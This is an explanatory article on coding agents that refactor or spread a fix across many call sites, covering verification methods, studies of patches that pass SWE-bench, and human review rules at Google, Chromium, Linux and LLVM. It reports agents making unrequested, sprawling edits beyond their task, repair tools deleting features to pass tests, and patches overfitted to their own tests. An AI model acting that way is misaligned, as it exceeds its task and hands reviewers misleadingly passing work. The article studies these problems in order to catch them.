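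Concurrency means that several parts of a program, called threads, run at the same time. In Java, the word `synchronized` prevents two threads from running a method on the same object at once. Suppose `add` is a synchronized method that increases a count, and a tool replaces the call with the method's contents:

```
void caller() { add(); }
void caller() { count++; }
```

Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 version of Eclipse that dropped the `synchronized` keyword during an automated rewrite. Without it, two threads that each add 1 to a shared counter can both read 5 and both write 6, so the program loses one of the increases. A single-threaded test gives the same result with or without the keyword, and a multithreaded test may fail only occasionally.

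### What agents refactor

Coding agents do a lot of refactoring, often as part of other work. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits in which coding agents changed Java code, drawn from 1,613 open-source projects. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits. The program RefactoringMiner compared the syntax trees before and after each commit and found 51,412 refactorings.

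Of these changes, 18,801 (36.6%) were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. The true share may be higher, because Horikawa and colleagues counted a message as mentioning refactoring if it contained any expression on a list that included all words beginning with "fix", "add" or "chang", and messages for ordinary bug fixes often contain such words. They advise developers to make agents put refactoring in separate commits, because mixing it with other changes makes it harder to verify that behavior has stayed the same.

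In the commits that mentioned refactoring, agents chose much the same operations as people. The most common were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%). But over half of the refactorings changed the outward form of a class, method or field, which often requires edits to the code that uses it. Some commits also moved many classes at once. Class moves made up 5.3% of the refactorings, and nearly a third of them were in five commits, an average of roughly 110 moves each.

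*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which an agent that had to remove three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files.

Horikawa and colleagues measured how often agents refactor, but not whether the program's behavior stayed the same. RefactoringMiner recognizes an operation by the shape of the edit, so it can identify a pull-up that changes 1 to 2 as the same operation as a correct one. The projects accepted 86.9% of the pull requests (proposed changes) in the study, but people can accept a change without noticing that it alters behavior. The researchers also measured the effect on code quality, which was small. For example, the median commit left the number of known design problems unchanged.

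### From refactoring tools to agents

The traps in the catalogue come from the programming language, so an agent editing the same code faces them too. Tian and colleagues studied 3,691 patches for Java bugs and feature requests, written by agents using models from 2024 and 2025. About 21% contained refactorings that nobody had asked for, compared with 37% of the developers' own patches. After adjusting for task difficulty, model and patch size, the odds that a patch compiled were 58% lower if it contained such refactorings, and 77% lower if it refactored whole methods. This doesn't prove that the refactorings caused the errors, since an agent having trouble with a task may also refactor more. But a model that assessed the refactorings found faults that included calls the agent hadn't updated, which a refactoring tool would normally handle.

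The compiler could catch those errors. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) also looked for wrong results. An agent refactored 24,620 short contest programs without access to their tests, once on its own judgment and once with a tool that pointed out design problems. With the tool, it made fewer cosmetic edits and more structural ones, such as splitting up a long function. The share of programs it improved without breaking rose by 21 to 26 percentage points.

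However, when the agent broke a program with the tool's help, the program was more likely to run but give wrong answers than when the agent broke one without it. On the worst code, the tool's advice lowered the success rate because more of the rewritten programs failed their tests. The agent used a small model, and one of the researchers works for the company that sells the tool, so the improvement may not be as large elsewhere. The shift towards wrong answers seems more likely to occur elsewhere, because a structural edit gives an agent more chances to change what the code does.

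The failure rates of refactoring tools don't carry over to agents, because a tool offers a fixed set of operations and an agent can make almost any edit. A tool's developers can fix a bug for every user once it is found, although this may take a while. Kim and colleagues had reported 25 bugs in Eclipse's operation for moving methods since 2012, 15 of which changed behavior, and by 2019 Eclipse's developers had fixed only six.

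An agent has no built-in list of preconditions that makes it stop, but it can read comments, investigate why `m` called `super.k()`, and run the program and its tests.

The preconditions from refactoring tools are still useful to a coding agent. Before editing each site, the agent can check whether the new name already has a meaning there, whether a subclass overrides the method, whether the value can be null, and whether the method is synchronized. It can then skip the doubtful sites, as the shop's codemod does with its 12 retries.

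Kim and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid editing most of the call sites. When a tool moves a method, it can leave the old one in place with a single line that calls the new one. Existing calls stay as they were, so the expressions in them run in the same order and no side effect disappears or happens twice. The remaining line still crashes if the object it passes the call to is null, but a reviewer can check for that in one new line instead of in an edit at every call.

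## Checking behavior when the tests already pass

When an agent repairs one fault, it often has a test that failed before the edit and passes afterwards. That is fairly good evidence for the repair at that site, but the agent usually has no such test for copies of the fix. In the invented shop, the tests for the other 239 calls to `get_discount` already passed before the agent's edit, so a pass afterwards doesn't show that the edit was necessary. It only rules out some kinds of damage at the sites the tests reach.

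Researchers who build automated program repair tools faced this problem long before coding agents existed. They call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests and correct if it does what the programmers intended. A plausible patch can be wrong in any behavior that the tests don't check.

### What GenProg's patches did

GenProg, the best-known early repair tool, makes random edits to a faulty program, favors the versions that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches failed at least one test, but errors in the scripts that ran the tests had hidden the failures. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and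 colleagues, 2026), some scripts checked only a weak substitute for the program's output. The PHP setup used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results.

Qi and colleagues corrected these errors and still found far more plausible patches than correct ones. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three. If a feature crashes and no test requires it to work, removing it is an easy way to pass. When they added tests that exposed the errors and gave them to GenProg, it found no patches, according to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020).

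*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested automated repair tools on 998 bugs in small programs written by students. Each program had two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one to judge it. Many patches overfitted, meaning that they passed the guiding suite but failed the other, and they often broke behavior that the guiding suite tested poorly. Novice programmers overfitted too. Suites with better coverage led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them, which is a bad sign for any method that edits mostly working code.

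### Passing patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. It doesn't run the project's other tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. When they ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

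They then compared each agent's patch with the developer's, using a tool called PatchDiff that works in three steps:

1. Find functions that lead to the changed code and that existing tests call directly, because developers usually have definite expectations of these.
2. Show a language model both patches and ask it for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. Run each test 20 times with each patch, and keep it only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

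PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests. A difference isn't always an error, so the researchers checked 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. They assume that the sample is typical and count every undecided patch as acceptable.

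One of the wrong patches closely resembles the shop's. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when a setting called `evaluate` was off, it also rejected ordinary points. The agent made SymPy skip the check whenever the setting was off, so it accepted ordinary points but also imaginary coordinates. Another wrong patch, for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, repaired one place where a fractional setting caused an error but missed related code that still failed for some fractions.

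These agents date from around 2024, but stronger tests also reject many patches from later agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and added tests for most of the tasks' weak points. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues note that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks at first depended on details of the developer's own patch, so the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar problem with the tests in ordinary pull requests, which developers write to check one particular change. The 19.8% is therefore the rate at which stricter tests rejected patches, and the share of patches that are wrong may be lower.

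METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses human reviewers instead of more tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 pull requests by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' passing patches. On average, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

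Some of those rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, so they don't show that half of the passing patches behaved wrongly. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. On these projects, failing the tests is therefore much stronger evidence against a patch than passing is in its favor.

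All these patches were single repairs, and every task had at least one test that targeted the fault. Most sites in a wide change have no such test, so passing tests are probably weaker evidence that the fix is correct there.

### Rewritten code that behaves differently

A refactoring has no fault to fix, so the new code can be checked against the old. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 short Python programs and functions, with instructions to return the code unchanged if they couldn't change it safely. The researchers then used differential fuzzing: they ran each pair of old and new code on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted the refactoring as not equivalent if any output differed.

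Excluding code that failed to compile or took too long, there were 3,538 refactorings, of which 933 (26%) were not equivalent to the original code. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests passed for 202 of the 933, so they missed about 22% of the changes in behavior. More tests didn't help much. The tests missed a little over a fifth of the changes both in a collection with 21 tests per problem and in one with only 3.

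If the other 2,605 refactorings, in which fuzzing found no difference, also passed their tests, then 202 of 2,807 passing refactorings, or about 7%, had changed behavior. That is a minimum, since the fuzzer may have missed some differences too.

These figures are weak evidence of how often current agents make such errors. CodeLlama is from 2023, and StarChat2, Codestral, Qwen-2.5-Coder and GPT-4o are from 2024. Only Olmo-3, from late 2025, was new at the time of the study, and it changed behavior in 22% of cases. The finding about the tests will probably hold for longer, because the gaps were in the tests and not in the models. However, newer models may make subtler mistakes, and the same tests would miss a larger share of those.

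### Seven checks and the 12 retries

Several checks can add to what the existing tests show, and they take very different amounts of effort. The table shows each one applied to the agent's original edit of all 240 calls in the invented shop.

| Check | Main cost | Would it reveal the lost retries? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Seconds or minutes of computing | Yes, with type annotations and an optional setting |
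| Tests that reach each edited site | One run of the test suite | No, because the stand-in always returns a value |
| Differential testing | Running two versions on suitable inputs | Yes, if the record arrives late in some run |
| Generated tests | Writing them and checking the expected results | Only if one of them includes a late record |
| Deliberate small bugs | Up to one test run per bug | It would reveal that no test covers the retries |
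| Proof of equivalence | Expert work, or a small enough function | Yes, if the proof allows for `None` |
| A model as judge | Little computing, but people must check the answers | Probably, if the model sees the lines around each edit |

### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler checks every line it compiles, including code that no test runs. Cook found the kernel allocations with mismatched types this way. But a compiler can't detect a wrong value of the right type, such as a discount of 10 instead of 0.1, because both are numbers.

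Python doesn't check types before it runs a program, but optional tools such as mypy do. If the shop's programmers declare that `get_discount` returns `float | None`, meaning a number or `None`, mypy reports an error wherever annotated code subtracts the result from 1. Mypy would have listed the calls that could crash before anyone edited them.

These errors disappear after the edit, so the mistake is easy to miss. With the setting `warn_unreachable`, which is off by default, mypy reports code that can never run, and it would flag the retry at each of the 12 sites. Few other checks would catch the mistake with so little effort, and a team can turn the setting on for a wide change even if it produces too many warnings for everyday use.

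### Tests that reach each edited site

The next step is to make sure that the tests really ran. Qi and colleagues found a problem of this kind with GenProg, and Wu and colleagues describe another study in which fixing only the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. It also makes sense to run the whole suite instead of only the files that seem relevant, because that was enough to expose the 68 wrong patches in Wang, Pradel and Liu's study.

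A coverage tool records which lines run during the tests. For a wide change, the number of edited sites that no test runs is more useful than the overall coverage percentage, which can be high even when the tests run none of the edited sites. An agent can list those sites and either write tests for them or leave them for a person to read.

A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. Yu and colleagues give an example from the web framework Django, where a task required the program to pass a database password to another program. That works only if the password is text, so the developer's patch converts it first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed even though the test ran the faulty line. The shop's tests have the same weakness.

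### Running the old and new versions side by side

Differential testing uses the old version's output as the expected result. This avoids having to decide what the right answer is, one of the hardest parts of writing a test. It works best when a change should preserve behavior, because then any difference needs an explanation.

Renaming or moving code can make it hard to compare behavior before and after a change, since a test that calls a function by its old name won't compile against the new version. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing unchanged code that calls the changed code. Where there is no suitable caller, a language model writes one that compiles with both versions. The model then writes tests for the callers, and SemaDiff runs the same tests before and after the commit.

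The evaluation of SemaDiff used 183 commits from seven Java projects. All contained refactorings, sometimes mixed with other changes. Three researchers had first decided by hand which commits changed behavior. Every commit that SemaDiff flagged did change behavior (100% precision), but it flagged only 59% of the commits that did (its recall). When it found no difference, it was right about 69% of the time. A reported difference is therefore strong evidence that behavior changed, but finding none is fairly weak evidence that behavior stayed the same.

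Existing callers revealed only about 15% of the behavior changes that SemaDiff detected. In about half the cases, no code in the project called the changed code, which is common in libraries that other projects use. In other cases the call was hard to reach, for example because it came after a network login. Testing a wide change through a few ordinary uses of the program could miss most of the differences for the same reasons.

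One commit in the study shows how small a behavior-changing edit can be. A function used to copy text fragments into a new list and return it. A developer shortened this to `return Arrays.asList(tokens)`, which returns a list with the same contents but a fixed size. Code that only reads the list still works, but code that adds an item to it now crashes.

### A test with a late record

For the invented shop, the old version is the code before the agent's edit. Suppose that the function `price_for` contains one of the 12 retries, and that the retry asks for the discount again. The differential test replaces `get_discount` with a stand-in that returns `None` at the first request and 0.1 at the second, as if the record had arrived late:

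```
def run(shop):
    answers = iter([None, 0.1])
    shop.get_discount = lambda c: next(answers)
    try:
        return shop.price_for("customer 7", 100)
    except TypeError:
        return "crash"

before, after = run(old_shop), run(new_shop)
assert after != "crash"
assert before in ("crash", after)
```

`old_shop` and `new_shop` are the two versions of the code, and `assert` makes the test fail if the condition after it is false. In the old version, the program receives `None`, tries again, gets 0.1 and charges 90. In the new version, `or 0` turns `None` into 0, so the program never tries again and charges 100. The last line fails because the old version's result, 90, is neither a crash nor equal to 100, and this failure exposes the lost retry.

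The test has two assertions because this change was supposed to alter some behavior. At the price page and the other sites that needed the fix, the old version crashes on `None` and the new one charges the full price, so a test requiring identical results would fail at all 228 of them. This test allows the price to differ only where the old version crashed, so a failure of the last line means over-application. The assertion above it fails if the new version still crashes, which means a missed site.

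With its precondition in place, the codemod leaves the 12 retries unchanged, and both assertions hold. But the test accepts any price at a site that used to crash, so someone who knows the shop still has to confirm that zero was the right discount there.

The choice of input matters more than the number of runs. A fuzzer could try a million customers and prices without finding the fault if the stand-in always returned 0.1. For code like this, the inputs include what other machines send back and when. Dristi and Dwyer's short programs were easier to test because everything that affected the result was in the input. In larger systems, the old and new versions may also send emails or charge cards, so a tester has to replace those parts before running both.

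### Tests that an agent writes

An agent can write hundreds of tests in the time a person needs for a few, but it then has to decide the correct result for each one. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, recommend recording who chose each input, who decided the expected result and what confirmed it. If the same agent did all three, its tests may repeat its mistake about `None` and require the full price when the record is late.

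Tests written by recent agents are better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 combinations of agent and model write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% and accepted 67%.

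GPT-5.6-sol had the best result in the study, but its tests gave the right verdict on every patch in only 9.2% of tasks. That measure is very strict, since tasks average about 133 patches and one wrong verdict fails the task. The researchers had also removed the easiest tasks, and they used each benchmark's own tests to decide which patches were correct.

In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

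A pass is also less informative when the agent has used the tests to revise its patch. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed a set of generated tests, and 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation. After further rounds of revision against the generated tests, 251 patches passed and 64 (25%) failed the hidden evaluation. The extra rounds therefore added 8 patches that passed the hidden evaluation and 14 that failed it. The model is old, but the problem applies to any agent that keeps revising until its tests pass.

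One precaution is to have the agent write tests against the old code before it edits anything, and leave them unchanged afterwards. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, found that models can stick to a program's original behavior even without seeing it. The researchers changed single lines of published contest programs to alter their behavior, then asked eight models, in fresh sessions, for tests that would pass on the changed versions. About a fifth of the tests failed, and over 99% of those passed on the original programs.

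The researchers suspect that the models remembered the original code from training. An agent can't rely on such memory for a company's private code, so if it sees only the edited version, it has no record of what the program used to do.

### Planting deliberate bugs

Mutation testing evaluates the tests rather than the change. A tool introduces small errors into the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If the tests still pass, they would also miss that error in a real edit. In Goel and colleagues' study of over-editing, tests that agents had added detected 68% of the mutants, and the projects' regression tests detected 46%.

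Somebody could delete one `retry()` from the shop's original code and run the tests, without needing to understand what `None` means. The tests would all pass, which would show that the suite doesn't catch a lost retry. Repeating this at every edited site would take 40 hours of computing, with 240 mutants and a ten-minute test suite. A coverage record would greatly reduce that time, because each mutant needs only the tests that reach it.

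Mechanical mutants can be too crude to resemble an agent's mistakes. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model write wrong patches that looked reasonable and passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to reject them. Three models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the developer's, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and a test suite should accept those. For a wide change, an agent could make a few realistic mutants for each group of sites instead of many for each line.

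### Proving that two versions are equivalent

A proof can cover every input, including those the tests don't try. A common approach is to translate the code before and after the fix into logical formulas, then use a program called a solver to search for an input on which the two versions differ. If the solver shows no such input exists, the versions are equivalent under the assumptions built into the formulas. No method can do this for every pair of programs, and loops, databases and communication with other machines make it much harder. The approach is most practical for short functions.

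Even the shop's one-line edit can change a result. If the discount `d` is any number except zero, `d or 0` returns `d`. If `d` is 0.0, it returns the integer 0, so a price of 100 stays 100 instead of becoming 100.0. Python treats these as equal, so an ordinary test would still pass, but a page that prints the price might look slightly different. Whoever writes the proof has to decide whether that counts as the same behavior.

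A proof is also only as reliable as its description of the surrounding code. If the formulas allow `get_discount` to return `None`, the solver immediately finds the lost retry. If they assume it always returns a number, as the stand-in in the tests does, the solver can prove the faulty edit correct at all 12 sites.

### Asking a model whether behavior changed

A language model can also compare the two versions without running them. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 226 bugs that users reported in Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. The rewritten code didn't compile in 185 cases and behaved differently in 41. GPT-5.4 identified 93.8% of the bugs, for about 79 cents in total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified all but one.

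Those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on a real codebase. The programs averaged about 11 lines, and many of the bug reports had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. When the researchers minimized the randomness of GPT-5.4's output, it identified only 59% of the behavior changes, down from 93%.

A judge can also raise false alarms. On 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 2, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B flagged 7. In the SemaDiff study, Ayub and colleagues asked three models directly whether each commit had changed behavior. The models were right in 78% to 86% of cases, compared with 76% for SemaDiff, and they found more of the changes. But more than 15% of their alarms were false, while SemaDiff raised no false alarms.

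In a wide change, false alarms add up. If a judge objected to 4% of the shop's 228 correct edits, it would raise about nine false alarms in addition to any real ones, and somebody would have to look into each. The 12 real faults are so alike that the judge might well find all of them or none.

Gheyi and colleagues required a model that reported a behavior change to write a test for it, and counted the answer only if the test passed on one version of the code and failed on the other. A programmer can run such a test to confirm the change without trusting the model's reasoning, but no single test can confirm that behavior is unchanged.

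## Reviewing and approving a wide change

Once the automatic checks have run on an ordinary change, a colleague reads the diff and decides whether it goes into the codebase. That works badly for hundreds of nearly identical edits in code that belongs to a dozen teams, because most readers stop paying attention long before the end. Google and the Chromium project have special procedures for such changes, but they designed them for human authors, who at Google mostly use codemods. Some of what makes the procedures safe is missing when a coding agent generalizes a fix on its own.

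### How Google approves a large-scale change

A change counts as large-scale at Google if its edits belong together but nobody could practically submit them as one commit. In *Large-Scale Changes*, Wright gives several reasons for this, including that the version control system may be unable to handle so many files at once and that other engineers may keep editing the files before the change is ready. The definition sets no fixed size, so a change that is large-scale at one company may be routine at another. Google's largest changes have touched millions of references.

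An engineer proposing such a change first writes a short document with the reason for it, an estimate of how many shards it will produce, and answers to questions reviewers are likely to ask. The owners of the function or library check the plan, which then goes to a group of about a dozen experienced engineers who oversee all large-scale changes. The group approves nearly everything. According to Wright, it has refused outright only changes it thought dangerous, such as replacing every `NULL` with the newer `nullptr`, or almost worthless, such as converting British spelling to American. More often, it tells the engineer who should review the edits. The group has become more lenient with experience.

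A program called Rosie then splits the change into shards along the boundaries between projects and their owners. Each shard has to work without the others, and Google runs every test that depends on the shard's files, directly or indirectly. The same tests may run many times, but Wright thinks this is a good use of computing time because the cause of a failure is far easier to find among 25 files than among 10,000. Google ignores tests that have recently been flaky, meaning that they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, because it has more confidence in an automatic, behavior-preserving edit than in a flaky test.

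Every shard also goes through code review. Owners of the affected code may question an edit, and its author has to answer as in any other review, but owners can't veto the wider change. They can appeal to the committee, though they rarely do. Wright admits that owners often only skim these shards because they have come to trust the engineers who send them. Google therefore sends a shard to its local owner only if the review needs somebody who knows the surrounding code. The rest go to a "global approver", who knows the language or library well and may approve changes anywhere. Software approves those that match the expected pattern, and the global approver reads the few that don't, usually because somebody else has edited the same lines or the tool has malfunctioned.

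### Chromium's threshold of 30

Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, adapted Google's process and added a size threshold. Under Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes*, authors need advance approval if their change splits into 30 or more child changes, Chromium's equivalent of shards. The rules exempt changes with fewer than 29, so they don't seem to cover a change with exactly 29. If all the child changes have the same owners, the author can talk to one of them instead. Authors should get a first reply within two days, or within one working day if the change is low-risk and they ask for a faster answer.

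Before splitting up the change, the author has to convince a domain reviewer, someone with the expertise and authority to judge the idea. Chromium advises authors to ask anyone who might otherwise demand later that the whole change be undone. If the committee considers the change safe and uncontroversial, the author may temporarily override the usual owners, but a second person still has to approve each of the smaller changes. That person can check a few and then approve the whole set with one command. Other changes go to the local owners, who may refuse one but "must have a good reason". Preferring a different approach usually isn't enough.

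### Where an agent doesn't fit

Most of Google's large-scale changes have almost no effect on what the software does, whereas a generalized fix is supposed to change behavior. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether the new behavior is right at each kind of site, which pattern-matching software can't do. In the invented shop, the agent's original 240 edits all match the same pattern, so a global approver's software would approve the 12 faulty ones along with the rest. If the agent had written each edit differently, the software would send many more of them to a person, but mostly because they didn't match the pattern, whether or not they were faulty.

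Google also relies on the author's expertise. The teams that maintain a shared library usually make the large-scale changes to the code that uses it, because they know the library best and have seen the usual errors. A coding agent that has just fixed a crash on one page has examined only how one caller uses `get_discount`, but it may still write a confident, well-organized explanation. Owners who skim shards from engineers they trust will probably skim the agent's too, even though they don't have the same reason to trust it.

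Showing a function's owners the plan before anyone edits is the part of the process that would help most. If the shop's agent had asked, whoever maintains `get_discount` could have told it in one reply that `None` sometimes means a late record. But an agent that generalizes a fix in the middle of a repair skips this step, so the owners first hear of the idea when 240 edits are waiting for approval.

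A threshold based on the number of pieces doesn't solve this problem, because it measures a change's size rather than its reach. The repeated performance fixes that Qi and colleagues found usually covered only a few files. Even the 16-file Proto.Actor change could produce at most 16 child changes, well under Chromium's limit, and changing one line inside `get_discount` would produce only one. Chromium's threshold does suit its purpose, which is largely to protect reviewers from floods of requests.

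Splitting a change among local owners gives more people a chance to notice a fault than sending it to a single approver does. Suppose the shop's 12 faulty edits went to 12 different owners, each with an independent 20% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the lost retry. The chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. However, that owner may ask for a correction only in their own shard, and the other 11 faulty edits then go in. An objection about what the code does, unlike one about style, should therefore pause every shard until somebody has checked whether it applies elsewhere.

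### Rules for changes that agents write

Many open-source projects publish their rules for AI-written changes. The November 2026 version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding the `Signed-off-by` line that contributors use to certify their right to submit code. A human has to review all the generated code, add that line and take full responsibility. The agent "must never send anything itself".

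LLVM, which develops compilers and related tools, has a similar rule. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything it has written before asking others to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the rule after an increase in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025.

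The duty to read everything limits a wide change to what its human author is willing to read. Even Torvalds, who knew exactly what the edits were meant to do, soon tired of reading his own conversion of the kernel's memory allocations. Someone whose agent has produced 240 edits in a few minutes may be tempted to read ten and assume the rest are the same. LLVM also advises new contributors to start with small changes that they fully understand, which would be good advice for someone using an agent on unfamiliar code, too.

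Disclosure has been more controversial. Kernel contributors used to mark AI-assisted commits with an `Assisted-by` line that had to name the model. In July 2026, Brauner shortened the line to `Assisted-by: LLM` in *PATCH coding-assistants* (2026), arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and readers little information. In October, the kernel's developers dropped the requirement, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

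The maintainers were still interested in how contributors write their patches. In the mailing-list thread about removing the requirement, one explained that he used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, and another agreed. Neither needed a permanent tag for this. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the developers suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches.

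LPAR, a personal blog, strongly criticizes this decision, arguing that when serious defects turn up later, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused them. The concern has some merit, because cover letters often don't become part of a project's recorded history. For a generalized fix, though, it is more useful to know which edits came from the same decision than whether an AI made them, and the `Assisted-by: LLM` tag never recorded which edits belonged together. Chromium developers give all the child changes in a set the same hashtag, so someone who finds a fault in one can look up the others.

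As of June 2026, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* ask contributors to name their tools, explain which parts of the change the tools produced and how the change was tested, and include the input, such as a Coccinelle script or a prompt. A reviewer can learn a lot from a script, because it determines every edit, but less from a prompt. The shop's programmer might have typed only "fix the crash on the price page", which doesn't reveal that the agent assumed `None` always means "no discount". A reviewer of a generalized fix needs to see that assumption, so the agent should have to write down why it concluded that the other sites have the same fault.

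Another of the kernel's rules would have protected the shop, although the developers probably wrote it with false bug reports in mind. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to build a reproducer, a small program that demonstrates it, unless the bug is trivial. If the bug turns out not to be real, the assistant must stop. To follow this rule at every site, the agent would have had to make `get_discount` return `None` and watch for a crash. The 12 sites with a retry wouldn't have crashed, so the agent would have had no bug to fix there. The assistant must also report what it couldn't build, test or reproduce. In a wide change, reviewers could start with the sites where it reported that it couldn't reproduce the fault.

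### Who counts as a second person

Projects commonly bar human authors from approving their own changes. Chromium introduced its process partly to prevent self-review, and it requires "two sets of eyes" on each change. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account and the person who chose and assigned the task approves it, the change formally meets this rule, but only one human has looked at the code. That person may also share the agent's assumptions about the task.

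A second agent on the same model isn't an adequate replacement for a second human reviewer, since it may well make the same mistake as the first. LLVM doesn't allow automated tools to publish review comments that no human has checked, though contributors may use tools that keep a human involved. According to Posch, the kernel's developers have gone further in using AI for reviews, with a tool from Meta. An AI reviewer can find errors, but if a rule requires a second person, that should be someone who didn't give the agent its task.

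Outside contributors to Chromium can propose a large-scale change, but a Google employee has to sponsor them and hold the power to override owners. A similar procedure would suit agents well. A company could name one employee to sponsor an agent's change and a different one to review it.

### What acceptance rates measure

Projects accepted most of the agent pull requests that Horikawa and colleagues studied, whereas the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The two samples contain different kinds of changes, so the gap doesn't have a single explanation. Another difference is that the maintainers in METR's study didn't know who had written a patch, while in a real project the person who merges a change may be the one who requested it.

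The Proto.Actor change was merged after eight minutes, which allowed 30 seconds to review each file, unless the person who merged it had already read the code. Nothing suggests that the change was wrong. But a project that accepts a wide change this quickly relies mainly on its tests and its trust in the agent, so the acceptance adds little evidence that every edit is correct.

Reviewers can be quick to approve human-written code too. Code owners at Google treated shards from their colleagues in much the same way, and those colleagues had a long record of good changes. A high acceptance rate may mean that the changes are good or that nobody is looking closely. Finding out which would require comparing accepted changes with the faults that people later found in them.

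### The Amazon dispute

The best-known report of a company requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes is about Amazon, which denies having such a rule. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. According to the report, which Ars Technica republished as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor among others.

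The Financial Times also quoted an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that the meeting would introduce new safeguards, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Other outlets repeated this, including The Decoder, whose *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact and omits Amazon's denial.

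Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

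Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times claim that someone deleted the reference to AI from the meeting document before the meeting, and a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which relies on other outlets' accounts of internal documents, describes 90 days of extra approvals and documentation for about 335 important systems.

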